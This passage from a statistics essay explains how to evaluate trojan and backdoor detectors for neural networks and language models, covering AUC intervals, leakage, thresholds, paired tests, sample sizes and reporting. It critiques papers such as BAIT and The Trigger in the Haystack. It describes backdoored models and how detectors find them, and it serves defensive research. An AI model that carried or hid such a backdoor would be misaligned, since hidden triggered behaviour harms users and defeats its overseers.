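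*Computationally efficient confidence intervals for cross-validated area under the ROC curve estimates* (LeDell, Petersen and van der Laan, 2015) gives a faster method for AUC. It estimates the variance from how much each held-out case raises or lowers the AUC, much as DeLong's method does, and requires no retraining. Their software package, *cvAUC* (2022), handles both independent data and repeated measurements. The variance estimate converges to the correct value as the data grow, but this doesn't guarantee that it is accurate with 40 models. With two clean and two trojaned models in each of ten folds, comparisons within folds use only 40 of the 400 possible clean-trojaned pairs. If the detector ranks all 40 correctly, the estimated variance is zero.

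### When the held-out models are not really new

All these methods assume that the detector's builders did not use the held-out models in any training step, including feature selection, which is easy to overlook. Huster and colleagues choose their 1,000 weights by how well each one separates clean from trojaned models, and a network may have 100 million weights. Suppose none of them is related to trojans. With 12 clean and 11 trojaned models, the probability that a given weight separates the classes perfectly by chance, with either class having the higher values, is 2/1,352,078. On average, about 148 of the 100 million weights would do so. If an analyst selected those weights using all 23 models before cross-validation, a useless detector would appear perfect. The selection has to be repeated inside each fold, without the held-out models.

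Leakage also occurs when models on both sides of the split share something that future models will lack. According to Huster and colleagues, in most TrojAI rounds all the models of an architecture came from the same source model. A random hold-out then measures how well the detector works on other models fine-tuned from that source. If users will encounter models from other sources, the tester should hold out all the models from one source at a time. The same applies to triggers and data sets. For example, models trained with the same trigger phrase but different seeds all belong in the same fold.

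Huster and colleagues ran a test of this kind on 400 small networks that recognise items of clothing. They made two groups, each with half the clean models and all the trojaned models for one of two triggers, a checkerboard or a watermark. They trained the detector on one group and tested it on the other:

| Network type | Trigger in training | Trigger in testing | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | Watermark | Checkerboard | 0.83 |
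| Fully connected | Checkerboard | Watermark | 1.00 |
| Convolutional | Watermark | Checkerboard | 0.97 |
| Convolutional | Checkerboard | Watermark | 0.99 |

Without this separation, 20 training models were enough for an AUC above 0.95 on both types of network. The detector therefore performed well on an unfamiliar trigger in three cases and noticeably worse in one. But two triggers are a very small sample. For the fully connected networks, a t interval based on the AUCs of 0.83 and 1.00 has a margin of more than ±1, so it covers the whole range of possible AUCs.

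TrojAI's Round 13 was a harder test because the training and test models had different distributions and triggers. The same team's main detector got an AUC of 0.52, no better than guessing. Testing on a random hold-out of the training models could not have revealed this failure, because the held-out models would have come from the training distribution.

### A threshold set by a few clean models

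Many detectors need no trojaned models for training but need clean ones to set a threshold. A common rule is to flag any model that scores higher than all *n* clean reference models. Suppose a new clean model is exchangeable with these, meaning that every ordering of the *n* + 1 scores is equally likely. Each model then has the same chance of scoring highest, so the new model is falsely flagged with probability 1/(*n* + 1), which is 50% with one reference model and 5% with 19. Ties can only lower this probability.

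This is an average over all the sets of reference models that the tester might have drawn. Once the tester has set a threshold, its actual false-positive rate may be much higher or lower. The rate is above *x* only if all *n* reference models fall below the score that a share *x* of clean models exceed. As in a test with no false alarms, the chance of this is (1 − *x*)ⁿ, which gives:

| Clean reference models | Average false-positive rate | Median | Rate exceeded by 5% of thresholds |
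|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% | 95% |
| 5 | 17% | 13% | 45% |
| 19 | 5% | 3.6% | 15% |
| 59 | 1.7% | 1.2% | 5% |

A tester who wants 95% confidence that the false-positive rate is no more than 5% therefore needs 59 clean models, not 19. The tester could instead set the threshold at the second-highest score, which a new clean model exceeds with probability 2/(*n* + 1). With 39 reference models, the false-positive rate still averages 5%, but one threshold in 20 has a rate above 12%, compared with 15% when the threshold is the highest of 19 scores.

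The detection rate is just as unstable. In architecture C of the four-architecture example, the highest clean score is 0.70, and a threshold set at that score catches two of the five trojaned models. Without that clean model, the threshold would be 0.45 and the detector would catch four.

*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* set its threshold for Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small open language model, at the score of one held-out clean model. If new clean models are exchangeable with that one, on average half of them would trigger a false alarm. The paper reports no false positives on Qwen, but a threshold set at the clean model's own score can't flag that model. The lowest-scoring backdoored Qwen model scored only 1.34 times the threshold, so a clean reference model with a 35% higher score would have caused at least one miss.

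As a precaution, that study set its thresholds with clean models that had played no part in building the detector. The detector compares each suspect with a baseline from at least five other clean models. Five models form ten pairs, but these overlap, so they provide less information than ten independent comparisons. If the study had also used the baseline models to set the thresholds, those models would probably have looked unusually normal, because the baseline was fitted to them, and the thresholds would have been too low.

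Changing the training recipe also breaks exchangeability, as Khilar found when clean models trained at a lower learning rate exceeded the threshold. The 1/(*n* + 1) rule then no longer holds, and adding reference models trained with the old recipe does not restore it.

### Repeating the whole procedure

To estimate the uncertainty in a method for building detectors, an analyst can put every step inside the bootstrap:

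1. Redraw the training models with replacement, separately for clean and trojaned ones. If models share a source or trigger, redraw whole groups.
2. Repeat the feature selection, tuning and training from scratch. Keep all copies of a redrawn model on the same side of every split, or the detector will be tested on models it has already seen.
3. Redraw the clean reference models and reset the threshold.
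4. Redraw the test models, score them with the new detector and record the AUC and error rates.
5. Repeat all four steps many times, and use the standard deviation of each result as its standard error.

For the finished detector, the analyst keeps the original detector and threshold and repeats only the redrawing of test models.

The full procedure requires many fits but no newly trained networks. If Huster and colleagues tried nine values of *P*, one for each power of ten, with 30 hold-outs per value and a final fit, they ran 271 fits per classifier. Fifty redraws would take 13,550 fits and give a standard error accurate to about 10%, while 1,000 redraws would take 271,000 fits. Each redraw must also repeat the search through millions of weights. LeDell and colleagues developed their faster method because this repetition can take too long when even one cross-validated AUC is slow to compute.

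A bootstrap redraw of 40 training models contains only about 25 different ones, so the retrained detectors will tend to be worse than the original, especially if the method needs about 50. The spread of their results is more useful than their average, though it may also be too large. The bootstrap also handles the threshold poorly, as it does any maximum, so the formula (1 − *x*)ⁿ is a better guide to the false-positive rate.

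With more models, the analyst can measure the effect of the training set directly. The 250 labelled models for each task in the 2022 challenge could supply four separate training sets of 50, plus 50 models for testing. Training one detector on each set and comparing all four on the same test models would show how much the choice of training models matters. But four detectors give only a rough estimate. If their true AUCs are normally distributed, the 95% confidence interval for the standard deviation runs from 0.57 to 3.7 times the observed value.

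## Is one detector better than another?

Some trained models are hard for almost any detector to classify, such as a trojaned model whose trigger seldom works or a clean one with a natural flaw. If two detectors, X and Y, face different models, one of them may simply get an easier set. If both face the same models, an easy or hard set affects both results, and much of that luck cancels when the tester subtracts one result from the other:

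Var(*X* − *Y*) = Var(*X*) + Var(*Y*) − 2Cov(*X*, *Y*)

Here *X* and *Y* are the two detectors' results, such as accuracies or AUCs. Their covariance is positive if the detectors tend to do well on the same sets of models. If the two variances are equal and the correlation is *r*, pairing reduces the variance of the difference by a fraction *r*. When *r* is above 0.5, the difference then has a smaller standard error than either result.

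Miller calls this reduction "free" because it needs no new data, and *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) recommends paired comparison as a general rule. The covariance can also be negative, for example if one detector analyses weights, the other uses trigger inversion, and each fails where the other succeeds. Ignoring the pairing would then make the margin too narrow.

Checking whether two detectors' separate confidence intervals overlap is a common but poor way to test whether one is better. Two 95% intervals with equal standard errors just touch when the results are 3.92 standard errors apart. But a gap of 2.77 standard errors is enough to be significant at the 5% level if the results are independent, and 1.24 is enough if their correlation is 0.8.

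Wu and Kacker (2021), in *Standard Errors and Significance Testing in Data Analysis for Testing Classifiers*, compare two speaker recognition systems tested on the same recordings. Their error costs were 0.00216 and 0.00280, with overlapping intervals. Treating the costs as independent gives a p-value of 0.029. Accounting for their correlation of 0.82 reduces the p-value to less than one in a million. It also reduces the standard error of the difference from 0.00029 to 0.00012, well below the standard error of either system's cost. Correlations among the five systems in the paper ranged from 0.73 to 0.85. Trojan detectors' results may be less correlated, so a tester should estimate the correlation rather than assume it.

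### Forty models and seven disagreements

Suppose X and Y each classify the same 40 models as clean or trojaned:

| | Y right | Y wrong |
|---|---|---|
| X right | 30 | 6 |
| X wrong | 1 | 3 |

X is right on 36 of the 40 models (90%) and Y on 31 (77.5%), a gap of 12.5 percentage points. The McNemar test uses only the seven models on which exactly one detector is right. X is right on six of these and Y on one. If the detectors were equally accurate, X and Y would be equally likely to be right on each of the seven, and the chance of Y being right on at most one would be (1 + 7)/128, or 6.25%. Counting equally lopsided results in Y's favour doubles this, so the exact p-value is 0.125. A gap this large on 40 models could therefore easily be due to chance.

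The exact test is stricter than necessary. Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2013), in *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data*, calculated how often several versions of the test reject a true null hypothesis at the 5% level. With 35 to 60 pairs, the exact version did so 2.1% of the time on average. They recommend the mid-p version, which subtracts the probability of the observed split from the exact test's two-sided p-value. Its error rate averaged 3.7% in that range and stayed below 5% in all 9,595 scenarios they examined. In the example, the mid-p value is 0.125 − 7/128 = 0.070.

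A version based on the normal distribution gives a p-value of 0.059, so none of the three is significant at the 5% level. The textbook interval for the paired difference, 12.5 ± 12.4 points, just excludes zero, but the mid-p test is more reliable with only seven disagreements.

Both detectors also need sensible thresholds, or a difference in their results may come from the thresholds instead of the detectors. The tester can set each threshold on separate clean models so that both detectors have about the same false-positive rate, and then compare detection rates on the trojaned models alone.

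The McNemar test treats the 40 models as independent, so its p-value is 0.125 however X's six wins and Y's one win are distributed across architectures. Suppose the models come from four architectures, A to D, with ten models each. X has five of its wins in D and one in C, while Y's only win is in A. X's accuracy minus Y's is then −10, 0, 10 and 50 points for A to D. If the architectures are a sample from a wider population, the t interval for the average difference is 12.5 ± 42 points. X looks better on D, but these results provide almost no evidence about a fifth architecture. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) similarly notes that the same mean difference can come from small gains on most tasks or from a few large reversals.

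### Comparing two AUCs

AUC requires no threshold, but the two AUCs still share their test models. Let X be the detector that produced the earlier scores for architecture C, and suppose Y scores the same ten models, listed here in the same order:

| Models | Scores from X | Scores from Y |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.10, 0.20, 0.35, 0.45, 0.70 | 0.20, 0.15, 0.40, 0.55, 0.75 |
| Trojaned | 0.30, 0.55, 0.60, 0.80, 0.90 | 0.25, 0.50, 0.65, 0.70, 0.85 |

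X has an AUC of 0.80 and Y has 0.72. The paired version of DeLong's method takes each model's share of correctly ordered pairs, subtracts Y's share from X's and applies the single-detector formula to the differences. These are 0, 0.2, 0, 0.2 and 0 for the trojaned models and 0, 0, 0, 0.2 and 0.2 for the clean ones. Both sets have a variance of 0.012, so

Var(difference) = 0.012/5 + 0.012/5 = 0.0048

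and the standard error is 0.069. This is less than half the standard error of X's AUC (0.155) or Y's (0.181). Treating the two AUCs as independent would give 0.238. Even with the smaller figure, the difference is 0.08 ± 0.14, so the test does not establish that X is better.

A paired bootstrap also works for metrics that have no such formula:

1. Redraw five clean and five trojaned models with replacement.
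2. Calculate the metric for both detectors on those same ten picks.
3. Subtract one result from the other.
4. Repeat many times.

*Rethinking Synthetic Rationale Supervision for Disease Prediction* (2026), which compares medical prediction models, uses this method for several metrics and the paired DeLong test for AUC. Redrawing the models separately for detectors X and Y would lose the covariance between their results. If the claim covers new architectures, each redraw should start by sampling whole architectures and keep both detectors' results together.

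For X and Y, the paired bootstrap gives a standard error of 0.078. X is ahead in 73% of redraws and tied in the other 27%. Y is never ahead because the detectors agree on 23 of the 25 clean-trojaned pairs, X is right about the other two, and a redraw can only repeat or omit those two. This doesn't prove that Y can't be better, since the result depends on only two pairs of models. If both detectors had perfect AUCs, both methods would again give a margin of error of zero.

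### Multi-reader studies in medical imaging

Medical researchers who compare two kinds of scan must account for differences among both the patients and the doctors who read the scans. In a multi-reader, multi-case study, several doctors each read the same patients' images from both kinds of scan. Nancy Obuchowski and Howard Rockette proposed a widely used analysis in 1995, and Brandon Gallas and colleagues developed another in papers from 2006 and 2009. A recent study, *Artificial intelligence–assisted breast ultrasound*, still uses the Obuchowski-Rockette method.

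Hillis (2023), in *Roe and Metz identical-test simulation model for validating multi-reader methods of analysis*, sets out both methods. In the Obuchowski-Rockette model, the difference between two scans' average AUCs over *R* readers has variance

(2/*R*) × [σ_TR² + σ_ε² − Cov₁ + (*R* − 1)(Cov₂ − Cov₃)]

- σ_TR² measures how much the advantage of one scan over the other varies from reader to reader.
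- σ_ε² is the error variance of a single reader's AUC, which comes largely from the choice of patients.
- Cov₁ is the covariance between the errors of one reader's AUCs on the two scans.
- Cov₂ is the covariance between two readers' errors on the same scan.
- Cov₃ is the covariance between two readers' errors on different scans.

Adding patients reduces every term except σ_TR², which only more readers can average out. *Multireader sample size program for diagnostic studies* (Hillis and Schartz, 2018) illustrates this with estimates from a study of two kinds of MRI. To have an 80% chance of detecting an AUC difference of 0.05, a new study would need 170 patients with six readers, or 213 with five. With three readers, even 2,000 patients would not be enough.

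This design suits a comparison of two methods for building trojan detectors. Test models replace patients, the two methods replace the two scans, and training sets replace readers. The researcher uses each training set to build one detector by each method, then runs every detector on every test model. The result applies to new training sets as well as new test models. The design also suits questions about detectors in general, such as whether access to a clean source model helps them. For these questions, detectors replace readers, and the researcher runs each detector on the test models with and without the source model.

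The design does not suit a company choosing between two finished detectors, because the company cares about those two products, not the average of a population of detectors. With one detector per method and no wider population, *R* is 1, σ_TR² drops out, and the formula reduces to the paired comparison of two AUCs. Published detectors are also hardly a random sample of possible detectors. Hillis and Schartz recommend at least four readers for conclusions about readers in general, and four detectors chosen for convenience would be weaker evidence than four typical radiologists. The formula also treats patients, whose place is taken here by trained models, as independent, so it has no term for correlation between models that share an architecture or source model.

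Comparing nearly identical versions of a detector can also produce a negative variance estimate. Hillis simulated two identical tests with three readers and 25 cases per class, and the variance estimate that Gallas's method uses was negative in about 10% of data sets. The Obuchowski-Rockette method avoids this by setting Cov₂ − Cov₃ to zero when its estimate is negative.

### The best of many detectors

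Research papers usually compare a new method with several rivals, often with little evidence that it is better. In *False Promises in Medical Imaging AI?*, Christodoulou, Reinke and colleagues (2025) examined 347 medical-imaging papers from one conference. More than 80% claimed that a new method outperformed earlier ones, but only 13% of the papers on classification and 10% of those on segmentation used a significance test. For 86% of the classification papers, Christodoulou and colleagues estimated more than a 5% chance that the top method was no better than the runner-up. Papers seldom report how often competing methods are right on the same images, so the team had to estimate this from other data. Their conclusions held across a range of plausible values.

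They also warn against testing many versions on one test set and reporting the best. Suppose ten detectors are equally good and their errors are independent and normally distributed. On average, the highest score is 1.54 standard errors above the true value and the lowest is 1.54 below it. With 50 clean and 50 trojaned models and a true AUC of 0.80, the standard error is about 0.045, so the highest score would typically be 0.87 and the lowest 0.73.

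Testing all ten detectors on the same models reduces this effect, because shared luck raises or lowers every score together. If every pair of results has correlation *r*, the expected excess is 1.54 × √(1 − *r*) standard errors. At a correlation of 0.8, the winner would typically score 0.83. The tester can remove the bias by picking the winner first and then scoring it on a fresh set of models.

### Over-fitting and changing rankings in TrojAI

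TrojAI's test team ran the teams' detectors from Round 4, the February 2021 image round, on the training, test and holdout models to check for over-fitting. A detector over-fitted to its training models should do much better on them than on the other two sets. One tuned to the test set through repeated submissions should do much better on that set than on the holdout set.

The test team often found better results on training models. Three early submissions from Perspecta-PurdueRutgers did very well on the training models but poorly on the test and holdout models. Its next submission did worse on the training models but better on the other two sets, and met the round's performance target. The test team did not find significantly better results on the test set than on the holdout set.

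This is good evidence against severe tuning to the test set, but it can't rule out a small bias. If a team made 20 equally good submissions whose results had a correlation of 0.9, its best test result would be inflated by about 0.6 standard errors. The difference between one detector's results on test and holdout sets of equal size has a standard error 1.4 times that of a single result, so this bias would be hard to see.

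The test team also ran detectors from Rounds 2, 3 and 4 on the models from all three rounds. Among the Round 3 submissions, ARM-UCSD's did well on Round 3 models but poorly on the others. TrinitySRITrojAI's did slightly worse on Round 3 and slightly better on Rounds 2 and 4, so which team did better depended on the round. Among the Round 4 submissions, those from TrinitySRITrojAI and Perspecta-PurdueRutgers did well on Round 4 models. TrinitySRITrojAI's did poorly on the two earlier rounds, while some of Perspecta-PurdueRutgers's did well on Round 2 and reasonably well on Round 3.

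A ranking of detectors from one round may therefore not hold for another, even if the test has enough models to establish it for the first. However, these comparisons used cross-entropy, so some detectors may have ranked the models fairly well but scored badly because their probabilities were poorly calibrated.

### Reporting a ranking

*Developing and Maintaining an Open-Source Repository of AI Evaluations* (2025) criticises leaderboards that list average scores without margins of error, because readers will treat every difference as real. A ranking should give the paired difference between detectors, an interval for that difference and the correlation between their results, because readers can't work out the covariance from separate intervals for each detector.

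An analyst can also report each detector's chance of being the best. In the example with seven disagreements, if every probability of a disagreement favouring X was equally likely before the test, the chance that X is the more accurate detector is 96.5%. The remaining 3.5% is half the mid-p value of 0.070, which counts lopsided results in both directions. For more than two detectors, an analyst can use the paired bootstrap and count how often each one comes first. With few models, these shares tend to exaggerate the leader's advantage, because every redraw starts from results that include its good luck.

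Ten detectors form 45 pairs. If all ten were equally good and the analyst tested every pair at the 5% level, about two pairs would appear to differ by chance. The Bonferroni correction divides 5% by the number of comparisons, which gives 0.11% for 45 pairs. The exact McNemar test can reach that level only if two detectors disagree on at least 11 models, and with exactly 11, the same detector must be right every time.

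Comparing nine detectors with one baseline takes only nine tests, and nine such disagreements would be enough. *Dataset-Origin Signatures and Shortcut Learning in Screening Mammography AI* (2026) compares three training configurations with a baseline this way, using paired DeLong tests. It adjusts the p-values with Holm's method, which applies the full Bonferroni correction to the smallest p-value and progressively weaker corrections to the rest, stopping at the first p-value that is not significant after correction. The analyst has to choose the baseline before seeing the results. Using the best-performing detector as the baseline still amounts to searching all 45 pairs, because any of the ten detectors could have performed best.

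## How many models are needed, and what should be reported?

A tester can decide how wide a margin of error is acceptable and then solve the formulas for the number of models, ideally before training any of them.

### Clean models for a false-positive rate

If a detector flags none of its clean test models, the 95% upper bound on its false-positive rate falls below 5% at 59 models and below 1% at 299. But such a plan leaves no room for a single false alarm, and even a good detector will often raise one. With a true false-positive rate of 1%, it gets through 59 clean models without a false alarm only 55% of the time. The tester can allow for this by testing more models:

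| False alarms allowed | Clean models for a 5% bound | Clean models for a 1% bound | Chance that a detector with a true rate of 1% meets the 5% bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59 | 299 | 55% |
| 1 | 93 | 473 | 76% |
| 2 | 124 | 628 | 87% |

The tester has to fix the allowed number of false alarms in advance. Suppose someone tests 59 models, sees one false alarm and then trains 34 more to try to meet the second row. This gives the detector two chances to pass, so a detector with a true false-alarm rate of 5% will pass 7.5% of the time instead of 5%.

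### Models for an AUC

The Hanley-McNeil formula gives these approximate numbers of models per class for one architecture, with equal numbers of clean and trojaned models:

| True AUC | Margin of ±0.10 | Margin of ±0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 38 | 151 |
| 0.90 | 20 | 79 |
| 0.95 | 11 | 40 |

Halving the margin takes about four times as many models. These figures are for planning only, and the published interval should still be a Newcombe interval or something similar.

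Each of TrojAI's simpler image models took 5 to 10 A100 hours to train. At that rate, training the 40 models needed for a margin of ±0.10 at an AUC of 0.90 would take 200 to 400 hours. A margin of ±0.05 would take 790 to 1,580 hours, or one to two months on a single A100. Training the 299 clean models needed for a 1% bound would take two to four months.

In the earlier comparison of detectors X and Y, 40 models were too few to establish a gap of 12.5 percentage points. If that gap and the 17.5% rate of disagreement are real, about 86 models would give a McNemar test an 80% chance of detecting the gap. Testing each detector on a separate set of models would take about 272.

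### More models or more architectures?

A claim about architectures in general needs a different plan. If the tester examines *k* architectures, the variance of the mean AUC is

(τ² + *s*²)/*k*

where τ² is the between-architecture variance and *s*² is the sampling variance of one architecture's AUC. In the four-architecture example, τ² is about 0.020. With five models per class and an AUC of 0.82, *s*² is also about 0.020, so the standard error is √(0.040/4) = 0.100. Here is what the tester could get by doubling the budget to 80 models:

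| Design | Total models | Standard error | 95% margin for the mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 architectures, 10 models each | 40 | 0.100 | ±0.32 |
| 4 architectures, 20 models each | 80 | 0.086 | ±0.27 |
| 8 architectures, 10 models each | 80 | 0.071 | ±0.17 |
| 20 architectures, 4 models each | 80 | 0.063 | ±0.13 |

Eight architectures with ten models each give a standard error of 0.071, the same as an unlimited number of models of the original four architectures (√(0.020/4) ≈ 0.071). The margin of error is still smaller with eight architectures, because the multiplier from the t-distribution is 2.36, compared with 3.18 for four.

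The estimate of τ² is very rough, but the case for adding architectures hardly depends on it. Doubling the number of architectures halves the whole variance, while doubling the models per architecture roughly halves only *s*². The two options are about equally good if τ² is zero, and otherwise adding architectures is better.

The design with 20 architectures has the smallest margin, but each architecture's own AUC would be estimated from only four pairs of models. Each new architecture also takes staff time, because someone has to find settings that train it well and get the detector to run on it. If that work costs as much as training *c* models, and *s*² is roughly *v*/*m* for *m* models, the best number of models per architecture is √(*cv*/τ²). In the example, *v* is about 0.2 and τ² is 0.020, so if *c* is 10, the best number is √(10 × 0.2/0.020) = 10.

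Testing more models per architecture is better than adding architectures when the claim is about a specific architecture. A company that uses only architecture D learns little from tests on four new architectures. If all 40 extra models were of architecture D, the standard error of the AUC on D would fall from 0.19 to 0.08.

### Which models to include

Equal numbers of clean and trojaned models are a sensible default for AUC because a tester can't know in advance which class's scores will vary more. With 20 models and a true AUC of 0.90, the Hanley-McNeil standard error is 0.074 for ten trojaned and ten clean, 0.098 for five trojaned and 15 clean, and 0.071 for 15 trojaned and five clean. The last split has the lowest standard error only because the exponential assumption makes trojaned scores more variable.

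For estimating error rates, the mix of clean and trojaned test models should depend on how people will use the detector. Suppose a company screens 1,000 downloaded models, ten of them trojaned, with a detector that catches 90% of trojaned models and wrongly flags 5% of clean ones. The detector will flag nine trojaned models and about 50 clean ones. Catching every trojan would add one correct flag, while cutting the false-positive rate to 1% would remove about 40 false ones. This company needs to know the false-positive rate precisely, so most of its test models should be clean.

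The models should also differ in their training recipes and triggers if the claim covers more than one of each. In *BAIT*, Shen, Cheng and colleagues randomised the seed, number of training epochs and poisoning rate for most of the language models on which they tested their detector, so the differences between the models' scores reflect some of the variation a user would meet. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* includes a test on six models, each with a different trigger phrase. The method recovered part of the trigger from all six models with two of its reference baselines and from four with a third. That difference comes from only two models, and an exact McNemar test gives it a p-value of 0.5.

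Public model sets spare researchers from training their own models. TrojAI's collection is the largest source in this field, and Reese and colleagues write that the program wanted outside researchers to use it. But developers may have tuned their detector on the same models. Results from different papers can also depend on the quirks of the same model. For example, one backdoored Llama 2 model from Hugging Face is a test case in both *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) and *The Trigger in the Haystack*, a Microsoft paper, so success in both papers would still be evidence from only one model. Public sets are well suited to development and to adding architectures with little extra work, but the final test should include some newly trained models.

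### What recent papers report

The TrojAI leaderboard gave an interval for cross-entropy but not for AUC, according to NIST's documentation, *Results*. NIST was right to warn that the scores apply only to the data set tested, since Reese and colleagues found that techniques that worked on images often failed on language, and that teams had to do significant work to move between the two.

Three recent detector papers illustrate typical reporting. *CLIP-Inspector* (Jindal, Anand and colleagues, 2026) tests a trigger-inversion method on versions of CLIP, a model that matches images with text. For each of ten image data sets, the researchers trained one clean model and four backdoored ones, nearly all of the same architecture. They report 94% accuracy (47 of 50 models) and an AUC of 0.973, with no interval for either. The reporting is otherwise good. They fixed the threshold in advance and name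 the three models that the detector got wrong, so a reader can work out that it caught 38 of 40 backdoored models and flagged one of ten clean ones. However, their conclusion gives 94% as the share of backdoored models detected, when that share is 95%. Their tables also imply that the detector flagged one of the 38 for the wrong image class.

Shen and colleagues tested 153 language models. Their detector tries every possible first token of a reply and looks for a continuation that the model finds likely whatever the prompt. The large total consists of small groups:

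- four architectures with ten poisoned and ten benign models each
- three architectures with five of each, trained on a second data set
- four larger architectures with three poisoned and two benign models each
- 12 TrojAI models and 11 models for other attacks and for OpenAI's systems

Their tables give AUC to four decimal places with no intervals. All four results on the larger architectures have an AUC of 1.0000, but a useless detector would perfectly separate three poisoned models from two benign ones by chance in one test out of ten. The four results together are much stronger evidence, since a useless detector would get all four by chance only once in 10,000 attempts.

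One of the AUCs for five poisoned and five benign models is 0.9000. Without ties, an AUC from 25 pairs must be a multiple of 0.04, so 0.9000 requires at least one tie between a poisoned and a benign model. The paper describes its AUCs as calculated from raw scores, but yes-or-no verdicts would give exactly 0.9000 if the detector caught all five poisoned models and flagged one benign model. A list of the ten scores would show whether the AUC came from raw scores or verdicts.

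*The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) describes Microsoft's scanner, which prompts a language model to leak memorised training text and searches that text for triggers. In the main task, the scanner detected 36 of 41 poisoned models and flagged none of 13 clean ones. Each architecture had between one and 12 poisoned models. The paper gives Wilson intervals for how often altered triggers activate a backdoor, but not for the detection rates in its results table.

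All 41 models share one trigger and one behaviour, so the test shows how detection varies with architecture, fine-tuning method and seed, but not with the trigger. The scanner also caught five of six models in a second task, which used a different trigger. One of the six produced the unwanted behaviour on 86% of prompts without the trigger, compared with about 10% for the other two models of its architecture. The 86% figure may be a misprint, or the backdoor may have failed to stay hidden.

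The paper lists the outcome for every poisoned model, which shows that three of the five misses in the main task were among the 12 models fine-tuned with ordinary LoRA and only one was among the 17 with full fine-tuning. Its comparison with *BAIT* is harder to check. It gives *BAIT* detection rates of 0.428, 0.923 and 0.769 on groups of 6, 12 and 12 models, but groups of those sizes can't produce these rates. The rates match 3/7, 12/13 and 10/13, so each group may have contained an extra model. In Shen and colleagues' own main tests, *BAIT* caught 90% to 100% of poisoned models in every group. The gap shows that a high score can carry over poorly to another team's models, though differences in the models or in how each team ran the detector could explain it.

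The published counts are enough to calculate intervals for the main results:

| Result | 95% interval |
|---|---|
| Jindal and colleagues: 38 of 40 backdoored models caught | 83% to 99% |
| Jindal and colleagues: 1 of 10 clean models flagged | 2% to 40% |
| Bullwinkel and colleagues: 36 of 41 poisoned models caught | 74% to 95% |
| Bullwinkel and colleagues: 0 of 13 clean models flagged | 0% to 21% |
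| Shen and colleagues: AUC of 1.00 with 10 models per class | 0.80 to 1.00 |
| Shen and colleagues: AUC of 1.00 with 5 models per class | 0.64 to 1.00 |

The error-rate intervals use Wilson's method, except for the one-sided bound after zero false alarms, and the AUC intervals use Newcombe's. All these intervals assume the models are independent, so they are too narrow for claims about new data sets or triggers. The detectors clearly find many trojans, but their false-positive rates remain very uncertain.

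### A reporting checklist

Most of what these papers leave out would take little space:

| What to report | Why readers need it |
|---|---|
| Clean and trojaned models per architecture | A total of 153 can include groups of three and two, and readers need the counts to calculate an interval. |
| The score of every model | Readers can recalculate the AUC, try another threshold or make a paired comparison with a new detector. |
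| The unit of resampling | Redrawing prompts instead of models can make the standard error several times too small. |
| The interval method | Different methods can give very different intervals, especially for a perfect AUC. |
| The population that the claim covers | An interval for the tested architectures is usually too narrow for untested ones. |
| The source of the threshold | A threshold chosen on the test models makes the error rates look better than they are. |
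| Excluded and failed models | Leaving out weak backdoors can raise or lower the detection rate, depending on the detector. |
| The result for the worst architecture | An attacker who can choose the architecture may choose that one. |

Shen and colleagues set a good example of reporting failures by explaining in a footnote that they left one architecture out of their second data set because the attack did not work on it. The worst architecture's result also needs its own interval.

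In the four-architecture example, suppose the testers picked the architectures for convenience, left out no models and had no separate clean models for setting a threshold. Their results paragraph could read:

> The test covered 40 models, five clean and five trojaned for each of four architectures. The mean AUC, with equal weight for each architecture, was 0.82. The AUCs for each architecture, with Newcombe 95% intervals, were 1.00 (0.64 to 1.00) for A, 0.92 (0.55 to 0.99) for B, 0.80 (0.43 to 0.95) for C and 0.56 (0.24 to 0.83) for D. The results for C and D are compatible with chance. For new models of these four architectures, the 95% interval for the mean AUC is 0.69 to 0.95, from Hanley-McNeil standard errors with the trained model as the unit. For the mean over similar architectures, it is 0.51 to 1.00, from a t interval over the four AUCs, cut off at 1. This interval assumes that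 the four architectures are typical, although they are a convenience sample. The 95% prediction interval for a single new architecture is 0.09 to 1.00. The results include every model trained for the test. There are no error rates because there were no separate clean models for setting a threshold. The supplement lists each model's score, trigger and training recipe.

An abstract has much less room, but it can still report "mean AUC 0.82 on four architectures, ranging from 0.56 to 1.00". This is only a few words longer than "mean AUC 0.82 on 40 models", and it includes the weak result on D.
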